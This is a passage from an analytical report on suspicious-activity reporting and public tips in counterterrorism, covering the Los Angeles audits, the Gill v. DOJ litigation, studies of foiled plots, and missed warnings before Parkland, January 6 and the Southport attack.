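Of the "Other" reports, 53 percent, or about 47 people, explicitly described the person as Middle Eastern. With the seven recorded as Middle Eastern or Persian, that is roughly a fifth of everyone whose descent was recorded. The Inspector General gave no population share for comparison, and the census had no such category. This is still probably the clearest sign of a disparity in the audit, and it does not show up in an argument about the city's Black population. The Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports 2022* (2024) counted the group separately. In the 45 SARs from 2022 and 2023, 12 of the 44 people whose race was recorded were Middle Eastern.

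The disparity for Black residents seems to have shrunk after 2014. The Coalition's 30 percent figure was for people named in approved SARs. In 2016 and 2017, 15 of the 87 people named in approved SARs were Black, or 17 percent.

### Why the two sides disagree

The Inspector General's office mainly asked whether officers had followed the department's written order, which forbids them to treat race or religion as grounds for suspicion, and found that about 98 percent of the decisions in 2016 and 2017 complied. The Coalition asked who ended up in the files. Both can be right because the public started 84 percent of those reports, and an officer who follows the order perfectly can still pass on a pattern that began with the callers.

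Neither side had the ideal comparison group, everyone who behaved in a similar way where somebody could see them, because nobody counts those people. City population is a rough guide, since 59 percent of the SARs came from the department's West and Valley bureaus, which the Coalition describes as majority white. If few Black people live in those areas, a comparison with the whole city understates the disparity. Visitors and commuters could make the same comparison overstate it.

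Another test for bias is whether screeners reject more reports about one group, as they should if callers report that group on weaker grounds. In 2016 and 2017 the fusion center accepted 8 percent of the SARs about Hispanic people and 29 percent of those about white people, a gap that chance does not easily explain. This suggests that the reports about Hispanic people had weaker grounds. Reports about Black people and those recorded as "Other" were accepted at about the same rate as reports about white people, or a higher one. That is mildly reassuring, but the test only works if the screeners do not share the callers' prejudices. Staff at the center declined to tell the Inspector General why they reject reports.

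Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from any of these comparisons. They would give people the same account of a man photographing a train station, change only his name or described appearance, and ask each person whether they would call the police. None of the Los Angeles reviews included such a test, so we can't tell from them how much of the pattern comes from the callers.

There is even less evidence on chilling effects, in which people stop doing lawful things because they fear being reported. The Coalition invited the public to answer 13 questions about the police order's potential impact, but people who volunteer for such a survey are likely to be those already worried about the order. To measure a chilling effect, researchers would have to count some lawful activity, such as photography near public buildings, before and after people learned of the programme.

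The number of SARs in Los Angeles fell by 91 percent, from 246 in 2015 to 22 in 2023. Since 2020 officers have had to consult a specialist unit before writing one, which probably stopped many weak reports. The police also suggested that some people may now contact the FBI directly. If so, the city's audits would miss any bias in those reports. The Inspector General recommended replacing the annual audits with audits at his office's discretion.

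### Photography, speech and the written criteria

Threats made up 48 percent of the suspicious-activity reports that the Los Angeles police approved in 2016 and 2017. Photography accounted for only 17 percent, but four of the seven approvals that the Inspector General questioned concerned people taking pictures or filming in public. In one case, police inquiries had shown that the person's job probably explained the photographs. Two others involved filming police buildings, a practice of activists who call themselves First Amendment auditors. Officers also wrongly detained and searched someone who was filming outside a police station, and the department later upheld a complaint against two of the officers.

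The wording of the criteria made these mistakes easy to make. The Los Angeles order covered taking pictures "in a manner that would arouse suspicion in a reasonable person". This is nearly circular, since officers were to report photography as suspicious if it seemed suspicious. In 2015 federal officials narrowed their own version to photography in an "unusual or surreptitious manner" that suggests terrorism or another crime. Los Angeles adopted similar language in 2020.

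Speech is harder to handle, because what people say is often the best evidence of what they intend. In one SAR from the 2013/14 sample, a resident reported someone who supported terrorist attacks that were in the news but made no specific threat. The police approved the SAR, then withdrew it after the Inspector General objected that general support for terrorism was not a listed behaviour. Some attackers have surely voiced such support beforehand, but so have many more people who never attacked anyone.

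Stricter criteria do not always stop a report from being shared. In 2016 and 2017, the Los Angeles police rejected 19 SARs but sent their contents to the fusion center as ordinary tips. Fourteen of these identified the person involved. Some described declarations of allegiance to a terrorist organisation or talk of an attack, so the decision to forward them is understandable. The auditors saw no clear link to terrorism in others, and recommended written rules for sharing the contents of rejected SARs as tips.

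### Gill v. Department of Justice

Federal law already had a stricter threshold than the SAR standard. Under a 1978 Justice Department regulation, police may keep criminal intelligence about a person only if they have reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. The SAR standard requires behaviour "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or other crime. The Los Angeles police explained this as an articulable concern, in the mind of a reasonable observer, that the behaviour is related to terrorism. In *Gill et al v. Department of Justice et al* (2017), Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that both sides agreed the SAR standard was lower than reasonable suspicion.

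Five US citizens had brought the case in 2014. None of them had faced charges. The ACLU of Northern California's *Gill v. DOJ (Challenge to Federal Suspicious Activity Reporting)* describes how each came to the authorities' attention:

- James Prigoff, a well-known photographer of public art, was 76 when security guards in Boston told him to stop photographing a famous design on a gas storage tank. He never gave them his name, but months later an FBI agent came to his home in California and questioned a neighbour.
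- Aaron Conklin, a student and amateur photographer, was taking pictures outside an oil refinery. Sheriff's deputies searched his camera and car and told him he would go on an "NSA watchlist".
- Tariq Razak was looking for a county employment office inside a train station, where he had an appointment. The SAR described a Middle Eastern man surveying the exits and leaving with a woman in a "white burka head dress". He is of Pakistani descent, and the woman was his mother.
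- Khaled Ibrahim, a purchasing agent of Egyptian descent, tried to buy a large number of computers from Best Buy for his employer.
- Wiley Gill, a university custodian who had converted to Islam, may have been playing a video game when police searched his home without a warrant. The SAR mentioned his beard, his "pious demeanor" and his possible access to flight simulators.

Each report describes some observed behaviour, but Gill's would contain almost nothing if his religion were removed. Razak's and Ibrahim's would have read quite differently if the writer had asked each man one question, because Razak could have shown the appointment and Ibrahim could have named his employer.

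The plaintiffs challenged the standard under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, and not under the Constitution. They argued that the government should have invited public comment before adopting the standard, and that the standard was arbitrary because it conflicted with the 1978 regulation.

They lost on both points in the Ninth Circuit's *Wiley Gill v. DOJ* (2019). The appeals court accepted that it could review the standard, because the Justice Department can cut off an agency's access to eGuardian for violating it. But it held that the standard was not the kind of binding rule that requires public comment, because no listed behaviour, or combination of them, obliges an analyst to share a report. Analysts have to judge the context, and this discretion helped the government defend the standard even though it also left the standard open to bias.

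On the second point, the judges accepted the government's distinction between criminal intelligence and SARs. According to the opinion, as quoted by Courthouse News, tips and leads required only "mere suspicion". The court found this distinction consistent with the purpose of the SAR initiative, which is to let agencies compare fragments of information before anyone has a firm suspect. It acknowledged that some SARs, including those about the plaintiffs, fell short of reasonable suspicion, but it did not decide whether anyone should have written them.

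The government's wider defence was that the standard itself protects privacy. According to the administrative record that Seeborg quoted, a uniform process would produce better reports, and a focus on behaviour would reduce the risk of profiling by race or religion. The standard Gill challenged was already in force when police searched his home in 2012, yet an analyst vetted the report about his piety and passed it to the national network. The reports about Razak and Ibrahim also reached eGuardian. These cases show that vetting can fail badly, but not how often, because the ACLU found three of its plaintiffs through public records requests and naturally chose striking examples.

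The two sides also disagreed about how long unfounded reports stay on file. The ACLU said that federal databases keep SARs for up to 30 years, even after the FBI finds no link to terrorism. GAO had described a five-year limit. Seeborg noted that reports with no confirmed link apparently became unavailable on the shared network, and that the protocols included some measures for removing unfounded information.

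The ACLU suggested the phrase "reasonably indicative" during consultations on the first version of the standard, though it wanted reasonable suspicion for some kinds of information. The ACLU of Southern California and other groups later asked the Los Angeles police to require reasonable suspicion for every SAR.

A stricter rule might exclude fewer useful reports than the government feared. The reports from the Seattle Marines and the Los Angeles youth meeting would very likely meet a reasonable-suspicion standard, while the reports about Prigoff and Ibrahim would not. But these are memorable cases, and a stricter rule would also exclude the weaker reports that FBI officials wanted to see.

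### How vague criteria let prejudice in

Unequal reporting burdens a group even if its members are no more dangerous than anyone else. In an invented example, a minority makes up a tenth of a population of 10 million. In each group, one person in 100,000 is dangerous, and observers report half of the dangerous people. But they wrongly report 0.1 percent of harmless people in the majority and 0.3 percent in the minority.

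| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9 million | 1 million |
| Dangerous people | 90 | 10 |
| Dangerous people reported | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless people reported | about 9,000 | about 3,000 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 0.17% |

The minority's share of the false positives is

(0.1 × 0.003) / (0.1 × 0.003 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 25 percent,

although it is only 10 percent of the population. The extra reports find no additional dangerous people, and investigators have to check about 2,000 more harmless ones. There is also a risk that the bias will seem to confirm itself. An agency that looked only at the number of reports per head would conclude that the minority was three times as dangerous.

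Bias enters most easily when the behaviour is weak evidence of intent. Suppose an observer calls the police whenever he thinks the chance that someone is planning an attack exceeds one in 1,000. Before seeing any behaviour, he puts the chance at one in 10,000 for a white stranger and one in 1,000 for a stranger who looks Middle Eastern. He also thinks that photographing a bridge doubles the odds. If he sees a white man photographing a bridge, his estimate rises to about one in 5,000 and he doesn't call. If the man looks Middle Eastern, his estimate rises to about one in 500 and he calls. The behaviour is identical, so the different response comes entirely from his prior beliefs. If either man announced that he was going to blow up the bridge, the observer would call, because the announcement would raise the odds far above his threshold in both cases.

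A written criterion limits bias only if it specifies evidence strong enough to outweigh what the observer already believes. The same is true for a reviewer at an AI company who is told to flag "concerning" conversations. He can infer very little from a question about how explosives work, so he may judge the user by name, language or religion instead.

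## How terrorist and mass-violence plots were actually discovered

The SAR audits measure how many reports led to anything useful, and the results are usually disappointing. Other researchers start with known plots and trace each one back to the first clue that reached the authorities. Members of the public supplied a good share of those clues, which is the best evidence for public reporting.

### Tracing plots back to the first clue

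*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) provides the clearest coding of first clues. It examined 86 plots against US targets from 1999 to 2009. Plotters carried out 18 and authorities foiled 68. The study included only plots intended to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, and excluded hoaxes and cases that ended in acquittal. For each foiled plot, it recorded who first noticed and reported a clue, and it did not count existing informants as members of the public.

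By that rule, the public supplied the first clue in 29 percent of the foiled plots, federal law enforcement in 30 percent, state and local police in 22 percent, and intelligence agencies in 19 percent.

Members of the public brought 20 plots to light, 12 of them by telling the authorities about a specific plot. Only one of the 68 foiled plots was first discovered through a report of possible surveillance of a target, although posters and training videos tend to emphasise this behaviour. Police discovered another 12 plots while investigating something else, such as a robbery or a parole violation.

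Dahl (2011) gives a much higher figure in *The Plots that Failed*, but it covers more than public tips. He collected 176 failed plots against Americans at home and abroad from 1987 to October 2010. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders thwarted 89 of the domestic plots, and 66 of those (74 percent) involved "human intelligence". This category combines public tips with informants and undercover agents, and a plot counts if any of them helped at all. Public tips therefore contributed to at most 74 percent of the 89 plots.

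Dahl argued mainly against the idea that plots are discovered when a gifted analyst connects scattered facts. Strom and colleagues' findings support him. A link to another investigation or to existing intelligence triggered the full inquiry in only three of the 68 plots they studied, which makes the Seattle Marines' case look unusual. But both studies used public sources, so they would miss links that intelligence agencies kept secret.

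The think tank New America counted people instead of plots. In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) looked at 225 people with ties to al-Qaeda or its ideology whom the authorities had indicted, convicted or killed since September 2001. Tips from relatives or the local community started the investigations of 40 of them, and reports of suspicious activity from anyone else started those of 19. For another 62, the public record did not show what started the investigation, so the two kinds of tip together could account for anywhere from 26 to 54 percent of the 225.

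Counting people rather than plots also gives extra weight to tips about groups. In Raleigh, North Carolina, Daniel Boyd spoke openly about waging jihad abroad. Worshippers at his mosque complained, and the mosque eventually told the FBI. Earlier New America Foundation data list seven people under that one plot.

RAND, a research institute, looked beyond terrorism. Its researchers studied 640 attacks and plots from 1995 to 2020 that endangered, or would have endangered, at least four people in a public place. Public reporting prevented almost two-thirds of the foiled ones, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*. The method probably overrepresents tips a little. *Improving the Understanding of Mass Shooting Plots* (Hollywood, 2022) explains that the team combined 27 databases with news searches for phrases such as "prevented mass shooting", and the news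 is likely to cover a student who reports a classmate. The team also found more credible school threats than it could code. Even without any bias in the method, RAND's figure should be higher than the one in *Building on Clues*, because many of its plotters were pupils or employees, surrounded by people who knew them and rarely by FBI informants.

The US Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) covers 67 disrupted school plots from 2006 to 2018. Members of the community came forward in every case. Those who saw the plotters' messages or heard them talk were most often their friends, classmates and other peers.

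| Study | Public tips | Informants and undercover agents | Police on other business | Intercepts and other intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues, 68 foiled plots | 29% | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Bergen and colleagues, 225 people | 26% | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Dahl, 89 domestic plots | 74%, including informants | in the 74% | up to 16% | 12%, intercepts only |
| RAND, foiled mass attacks | almost 67% | – | – | – |

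The rows do not add up to 100 percent because some categories overlap and the table omits others. Public tips account for at least a quarter of cases in every study that counts them separately from informants.

### The same tips, counted two ways

The FBI opened only about one investigation for every 22 vetted SARs, and found nothing in many of those investigations. This doesn't contradict the finding above, because studies of plots measure the share of detected plots that began with a tip, while studies of SARs measure the share of tips that reveal a plot.

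In a hypothetical country, the public sends the police 100,000 tips in a year, and the authorities detect ten plots. No two tips concern the same plot.

| Source | Tips | Plots revealed | Share of detected plots | Tips per plot revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 95,000 | 1 | 10% | 95,000 |
| People who know the suspect | 4,900 | 4 | 40% | about 1,200 |
| Suppliers | 100 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
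| All tips | 100,000 | 6 | 60% | about 17,000 |
| Police and intelligence work | – | 4 | 40% | – |

Tips led to the discovery of six of the ten plots, or 60 percent, but more than 99.99 percent of tips revealed nothing. If a publicity campaign brought in another 100,000 vague tips from strangers and no new plots, the share of plots discovered through tips would stay at 60 percent, while the share of tips that revealed a plot would halve.

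Neither figure is recall. If ten more plots went undetected that year, tips caught six out of 20, or 30 percent.

Few real tips turn out to involve terrorism. Strom and colleagues describe an earlier project in which members of their team reviewed 1.3 million emergency calls to the Washington police over 20 months. More than 40,000 were about a suspicious person or vehicle. Fewer than 200 seemed potentially related to terrorism, mostly because someone was photographing or filming infrastructure, and none was confirmed. Officers who went to look usually found nobody there.

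A unit of about 25 people handled the more than 2.3 million tips that the FBI's online tip line had received since 2001. Even if all 20 plots that *Building on Clues* lists as exposed by the public had come in through that line, that would be one plot for every 115,000 tips. The comparison is rough, because the line takes tips about every kind of crime and the periods do not match exactly. But it suggests that finding plots by asking the general public for more tips takes a lot of work, and that the choice of whom to ask matters a great deal.

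### Two suppliers in Texas

In January 2006 a group of men in New Jersey took a videotape to a Circuit City store to have it copied onto a DVD. An employee watched it and saw men chanting and firing what he thought were automatic rifles. Dahl recounts that the employee went home unsure what to do, talked to his family, and concluded that judging the threat was "not my job or decision to make". He called the police the next day, and the FBI eventually arrested the men for plotting to attack the Fort Dix army base. The employee's job let him see something that a stranger could have seen only by following the men to a firing range.

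Suppliers usually see much less than that. In February 2011 Carolina Biological Supply, which sells to schools and laboratories, told the FBI about an order for concentrated phenol. Phenol has many lawful uses but can also be used to make an explosive. The buyer was Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas. According to the Justice Department, he falsely claimed to be associated with a university and said he wanted the phenol for personal research off campus.

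The freight company, Con-way, separately reported the same order to the Lubbock police and the FBI, because it did not appear to be for commercial use. Agents then searched Aldawsari's apartment and email. They found a journal in which he wrote that it was time for jihad, and messages listing possible targets. They arrested him later that month, and in 2012 a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

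The supplier knew which chemical Aldawsari wanted, at what concentration, and how he explained the purchase, and it could compare his order with those from real laboratories. The freight company didn't hear the explanation, but it knew what commercial shipments normally look like and could see that this one was going to a private individual. A neighbour would have seen only a student with a parcel. The two reports were less independent than they seem, since both concerned the same order, but each company applied its own knowledge of what is normal. Aldawsari had already bought two other chemicals he needed, apparently without alarming anyone, so this kind of detection has gaps.

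The other case came in July. Naser Abdo, a soldier absent without leave from a base in Kentucky, arrived by taxi at Guns Galore, a shop near Fort Hood in Texas. He bought six pounds of smokeless powder, some shotgun shells and a pistol magazine. The purchases were legal, but he asked what smokeless powder was, and this bothered Greg Ebert, the retired police officer who served him. People buy this powder to load their own ammunition, and they normally know exactly which kind they want.

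Ebert called the police, who used the taxi ride to trace Abdo to a motel and arrested him the next day with bomb-making materials. Abdo had planned to attack soldiers at a local restaurant, and he too received a life sentence. Ebert had noticed that Abdo was buying a large quantity of gun supplies but knew little about them, and only somebody who had served many ordinary buyers could have noticed that. The staff may also have been unusually alert because the man who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 had bought his pistol at the shop.

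A store worker's suspicion is not necessarily sound. Ebert's reason for suspicion would apply equally to a buyer of any background. It is hard to say the same of the Best Buy report about Khaled Ibrahim, one of the plaintiffs in *Gill*.

These cases are also rarer than their fame suggests. Strom and colleagues found that a purchase or stockpile of weapons or materials was not the first clue in any of the 68 plots foiled from 1999 to 2009, although later searches often found stockpiles. The researchers could not explain this. Perhaps most plotters buy ordinary things in ordinary amounts, or shops seldom report suspicious purchases. Nobody has published a count of the reports that gun shops and chemical suppliers make about harmless customers, so the precision of supplier reports is unknown. The same reasoning about what a seller can see applies to companies that make DNA to order.

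### What friends and relatives know

In an article for RAND, Irving describes a woman who found her grandson's plans for a school shooting and called for help. He had written about zip ties for the doors, bombs beneath the bleachers and a date in April to coincide with the anniversary of the Columbine massacre. A shopkeeper or patrol officer would not have seen what he wrote.

People close to attackers often know of their intentions in advance. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil et al., 2002) covers 37 school attacks from 1974 to 2000. In 30 of them, at least one person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it. In 28 of those 30, a friend, schoolmate or sibling knew. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) reports that in 64 percent of cases among 119 lone-actor terrorists, friends or family knew of the person's intention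 because he had told them.

People notice worrying behaviour far more often than they report it to the police. In an FBI study of 63 active shooters, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) found that at least one person who noticed such behaviour spoke to the future shooter directly in 83 percent of cases, at least one did nothing in 54 percent, and at least one told law enforcement in only 41 percent. The figures overlap because several people noticed something in most cases. The behaviour was often vaguer than a plan to kill, which makes it easier to understand why people did not go to the police.

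There is less evidence on what stops people from reporting. Pollack, Modzeleski and Rooney (2008), in *Prior Knowledge of Potential School-Based Violence*, interviewed 15 people who had known about a planned school attack or a related threat. Some did not believe their friend would go through with it, or thought there was plenty of time. Some expected to get into trouble if they spoke up. Those who trusted the staff at their school were more willing to come forward. Fifteen interviews are enough to identify plausible reasons, but too few to show which is most common.

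Relatives of a terrorism suspect face a harder choice, because a call may send a son or brother to prison for decades. Strom and colleagues warned that racial, ethnic or religious profiling puts trust at risk among people close to radical movements, but they did not measure this effect. If the effect is real, the biased reporting in the Los Angeles audits does harm beyond its false positives, because a family that has seen harmless neighbours questioned may decide not to call about a real threat.

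### School tip lines

Many American schools now have an anonymous tip line for students who are afraid to speak up. Operators often publish lists of attacks they say the line prevented, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the students who reported them would have told a teacher anyway.

One evaluation did have a control group. Hsieh and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 19 Miami middle schools either to get the Say Something reporting system, which combines a tip line with training in warning signs, or to carry on as before. They then surveyed students about reporting and about the violence they had encountered, and reported some benefits.

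The trial could not have shown whether the system stops planned attacks. The 67 school plots the Secret Service examined occurred over 13 years, or about five a year among the country's roughly 130,000 schools. At that rate, 19 schools would see one plot about every 1,300 years. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, they would see one about every 13 years. A trial large enough to measure prevented attacks would have to cover much of the country for years. The better argument for tip lines is that students also use them to report more common problems, such as bullying and threats of suicide, which researchers can count.

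### Stings, success stories and missing plots

Dahl admits that studying only failed plots cannot show whether there were also tips of the same kinds about plots that succeeded.

Some of the plots might never have existed without the government. In *Building on Clues*, 12 of the 68 foiled plots were discovered when a would-be attacker approached an undercover agent or informant. Dahl wrote that four men from Newburgh, New York, were apparently discovered this way when they tried to recruit an informant. In 2023 Colleen McMahon, the judge who had sentenced them, ordered three of them released and called the United States the real lead conspirator. Removing all 12 cases from *Building on Clues* would raise the public's share from 29 to 36 percent.

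But stings also make tips look more valuable than they are, because many stings begin with a tip. After the Circuit City employee's call, the FBI paid an informant to befriend the men in the video, added a second informant to check on the first, and watched the group for 15 months before arresting them in a sting. The tip exposed men with an interest in weapons and violence, but it is less clear how far they would have got without the informants.

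A tip can also be accurate without revealing a plot. In 2001 an anonymous letter told the FBI that men from Lackawanna, New York, had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. They had, and six of them later pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. Dahl uses the case to illustrate how intelligence foils plots, but also reports that nobody found firm evidence that the men intended an attack.

Agencies and their supporters have reasons to publicise successes. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted 19 foiled plots by 2007 and 40 by 2011. Carafano and Zuckerman (2011), in *40 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, took the total as a sign that US counterterrorism was working well, though a running total can only rise. In 2013 officials credited surveillance by the National Security Agency with stopping more than 50 plots or threats. Bergen and colleagues traced individual cases and found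 that the agency's bulk collection of American phone records had helped begin at most 1.8 percent of them. They found only one case in which the phone records may have been decisive, that of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, since prosecutors can discuss a shopkeeper's tip more freely than a wiretap. Bergen and colleagues acknowledged that the government had sometimes concealed the agency's role in cases, but doubted that it would hide its best examples while fighting to keep the programme. That seems reasonable for the bulk collection of phone records, but less so for other secret methods.

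The estimated share of plots stopped can also depend heavily on which plots a dataset leaves out. Strom and colleagues estimated that the United States was stopping about 80 percent of plots intended to kill people or destroy critical infrastructure. They excluded more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, partly because police give such cases lower priority. The authorities had foiled none of them in advance. The exclusion is defensible, but including these attacks would cut the share of plots stopped to 31 percent at most.

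The gap between foiled and completed attacks can mislead in both directions. Suppose 100 people each plan an attack and friends report 60 of them. The police stop 50 of those 60 and find ten others by other means.

| | Friends reported | Nobody reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foiled | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Carried out | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| All plots | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Friends will look much more reliable at reporting in a study of foiled plots than in a study of completed attacks. The FBI's figure of 41 percent comes from shooters who carried out their attacks, so it probably understates how often people report. Combining the two kinds of case would help, but *Averting Tragedy*, which compares thwarted with completed mass public shootings, notes that few studies cover thwarted ones.

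Even a combined dataset would miss most of the plans that people abandon. Dahl found that plotters had called off only nine of 176 plots themselves, and he suspected that other abandoned plots never become known. In the FBI's cases, the most common response to worrying behaviour was to talk to the person, and by definition this had failed in those cases. It must sometimes work, but then there is no tip or arrest for a researcher to count.

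## Warnings that reached the authorities and were not acted on

A friend or relative who reports someone still depends on the person who takes the call to act on it. On 5 January 2018, a person close to Nikolas Cruz, 19, called the FBI's national tip line. The caller described his guns, his desire to kill people, his erratic behaviour and his disturbing social media posts, and warned that he might attack a school. According to the FBI's statement, reproduced in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*, staff should have assessed the tip as a potential threat to life and forwarded it to the Miami field office, but they did not forward it. Less than six weeks later, Cruz killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida.

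### The Parkland tips and the hindsight defence

The FBI had received another tip in September 2017, about a YouTube comment in which a user called "Nikolas Cruz" said he was going to be "a professional school shooter". Agents investigated but did not identify the poster, according to MPR News' *FBI says it failed to investigate tip on Florida suspect* (2018).

The usual defence of an agency in this position is that hindsight makes one report stand out among thousands like it. The tip line received about 767,000 calls in 2017, an average of 2,101 a day. In more recent years the FBI has opened fewer than 18,000 tip-driven assessments annually. At that rate, about 98 percent of the calls would have led to no assessment, even if every assessment had begun with a call to this line. Anyone who reads the YouTube comment now recognises the name of a mass murderer, but an agent in 2017 saw a boast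 from an unknown account. The defence is fairly convincing for the September tip, although the name on the account turned out to be the commenter's real name.

The hindsight defense does not work for the January call, because the FBI's own protocols, written before the attack, already called for singling out such a report. The caller knew Cruz, said he had guns and described the kind of attack he might carry out. Cruz's name also matched the one on the September comment, which made both tips more credible. A heavy workload makes mistakes more likely, but staff did not need to spot a subtle pattern to recognize this threat.

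Losses of this kind multiply. Suppose people report 60 percent of planned attacks, and each report has to survive three hand-offs, for example from a call taker to a supervisor, then to a field office and finally to an agent. If each hand-off preserves 80 percent of the true warnings, the authorities act on

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 31 percent

of planned attacks. A publicity campaign that raised reporting to 70 percent would bring this to about 36 percent. Making each hand-off 90 percent reliable would bring it to about 44 percent without a single extra call. The numbers are invented, but a campaign also has a cost that they leave out, since more calls make every hand-off harder.

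After the shooting, Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, promised to assess how the bureau responds to information from the public. The FBI had made similar efforts after terrorist attacks, with mixed results.

### Cases the FBI had closed

In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of how the FBI had assessed possible homegrown violent extremists between October 2012 and September 2018. The FBI uses this term for people inspired by global jihad who became radicalised mainly in the United States and take no individual direction from a foreign group (DOJ OIG, 2020). Such extremists had carried out more than 20 attacks since September 2001. According to The Washington Times (2020), FBI agents had closed cases on at least six attackers who went on to kill 70 people between them. One was Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in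 2016.

The hindsight defence is strongest for these cases. GAO's figures for 2018 through 2024 imply that the FBI closed about 15,000 tip-driven assessments a year without converting them into investigations. If it closed them at the same rate during the six years of the audit, and one in ten concerned terrorism, it would have closed about 9,000 terrorism assessments. Even if all six attackers were among them, agents would have had to keep watching about 1,500 people to catch each one. Agents had also looked into these men before closing the cases, whereas nobody looked into Cruz after the January call about him. Closing a case also has value because it ends official suspicion of someone who is probably innocent. Horowitz, the inspector general, called the area particularly challenging because the FBI has to preserve constitutional protections.

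But his main criticism was of what the FBI did after the attacks, and it did not depend on agents having predicted who would attack. The FBI tried to improve its assessment process and identified weaknesses. According to the extract published by 9News, it then failed to make sure the improvements became formal policy. Some field offices may not even have known about all the investigative tools they could use.

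### Threats before January 6, 2021

All ten federal agencies that GAO examined had identified potential threats of violence before a crowd attacked the US Capitol. Two of them, the FBI and the Capitol Police, had identified credible threats, according to GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2023). The agencies drew on investigations, public posts and tips from social media.

GAO found that the FBI did not follow its procedures for processing some of the threats that social media platforms had referred to it (Roll Call, *Watchdog report pans Capitol Police over Jan. 6 threat sharing*, 2023). As a result, staff never turned some tips into reports that other agencies could read (Barr, 2023). The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office did write about the threats, but it did not share those products with certain law enforcement partners (GAO, 2023).

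Hindsight is unlikely to explain these findings. The threats concerned a known event, so the FBI did not have to guess which of thousands of angry people would act at some unknown time and place. Analysts could have sorted the threats by date and location, and officials judged some of them credible before the attack.

Hindsight is a bigger problem for the further claim that better sharing would have prevented the attack. The Capitol Police had identified credible threats themselves. Their chief later acknowledged "systemic deficiencies" in the department's intelligence gathering and security planning before the attack, so the department might have failed to make good use of extra tips too.

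### The three Southport referrals

Britain has a more formal system for reporting people than the United States. Under its Prevent programme, schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies have a legal duty to identify and refer people who seem susceptible to radicalisation. Counter-terrorism police assess each referral and can close it or send it on towards a Channel panel, which arranges support and is made up of local representatives from the police, the council, social care and the health service.

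On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three young girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Schools had referred him to Prevent three times, and police had closed all three referrals without sending any to a panel.

The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, reconstructed what the authorities knew about the attacker. In October 2019, when he was 13, he told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill a pupil who he thought had bullied him. He admitted to police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times and would have used it if things got bad enough. The school expelled him. His new school, The Acorns, made the first referral on 5 December, after he looked up American school shootings in class and asked for a picture of a severed head.

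Six days later he went back to his old school with a modified hockey stick and a kitchen knife. Staff chased him, and he attacked a pupil at random with the stick. Prevent officers visited him at home in January 2020, where he told them that his teachers had taken his searches out of context. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) judged that this account lacked credibility. According to the inquiry, officers could have shown that he was lying by checking his account against the school's record of his browsing, but they closed the case on 31 January without seeing that record.

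The second referral, in February 2021, concerned social media posts about Muammar Gaddafi, the former ruler of Libya. The third came in April, when a teacher noticed a search about London Bridge on the boy's screen and thought he was unusually passionate about the IRA, MI5 and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In one note, police called this referral a possible "knee jerk" reaction to earlier advice that the school could refer him again.

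### A threshold that looked for ideology

Police closed the first referral because they saw no terrorism or extremism concerns, although they recognised that the boy was extremely vulnerable. The Home Office reviewer concluded that the decision had depended on whether he had an ideology, and that his case should have gone to Channel. The review was desk-based, and the officers had no chance to reply. However, CTPNW (2025), the regional counter-terrorism police, accepted that opportunities were missed in handling all three referrals, and that officers should have consulted a specialist unit that might have helped them understand his mental health.

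The campaign group Prevent Watch argues that this conclusion relies on hindsight. In its *Prevent Learning Review*, the group points out that 1,296 of 3,728 referrals (35 percent) were in the category for people with a vulnerability but no ideology or terrorism risk. It argues that police were right to close those cases, and that one terrible exception does not justify treating the whole category as dangerous.

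The argument is persuasive about the second and third referrals. A teenager who posts about Gaddafi, or who gets excited about the IRA in class, resembles many harmless teenagers. These referrals deserved attention only because of what had come before. The first referral is different because few children in that category can have admitted taking a knife to school to use on someone, and fewer still would have carried out an armed attack within a week. National guidance issued for Prevent staff in June 2019 also covered people obsessed with mass violence, and gave school shootings as an example. So the rules at the time allowed officers to keep the case open, as the FBI's rules did for the January call.

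An agency that waits for evidence of an imminent plan can miss dangerous people, as OpenAI did when it banned the future Tumbler Ridge shooter's account but did not tell the police.

The Home Office has since loosened the threshold for referrals to Prevent. In a further official review, Anderson (2025) recommended keeping Prevent open to people with a fascination for extreme violence. In response, the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) states that guidance published in February 2026 no longer requires a clear ideology.

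### Records that did not carry the risk forward

Police spelled the boy's surname three different ways in their case system. The supervisor who approved closing the second referral could not find the first. Better software might have helped a little, but the officer who assessed the second referral knew about the first, and so did the intelligence unit that had checked it.

The later assessments left out what the earlier record contained. Fourteen months after the boy attacked a pupil while carrying a knife, the second assessment listed his grievances, capabilities and intent as not evident. The third did the same, and it carried the second's date and reference number, so the officer had probably reused the old form. Linking reports by name will not prevent this if the person reading them treats each earlier closure as proof that there was nothing to worry about. In a policy introduced in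 January 2023, police warned that repeated referrals may mean a higher risk, particularly when officers closed the earlier ones quickly.

The same thing happened outside Prevent. In March 2020 the local youth justice service rated the boy's risk of causing serious harm as medium, apparently without knowing that he had said he intended to use the knives. By December it had reduced the rating to low.

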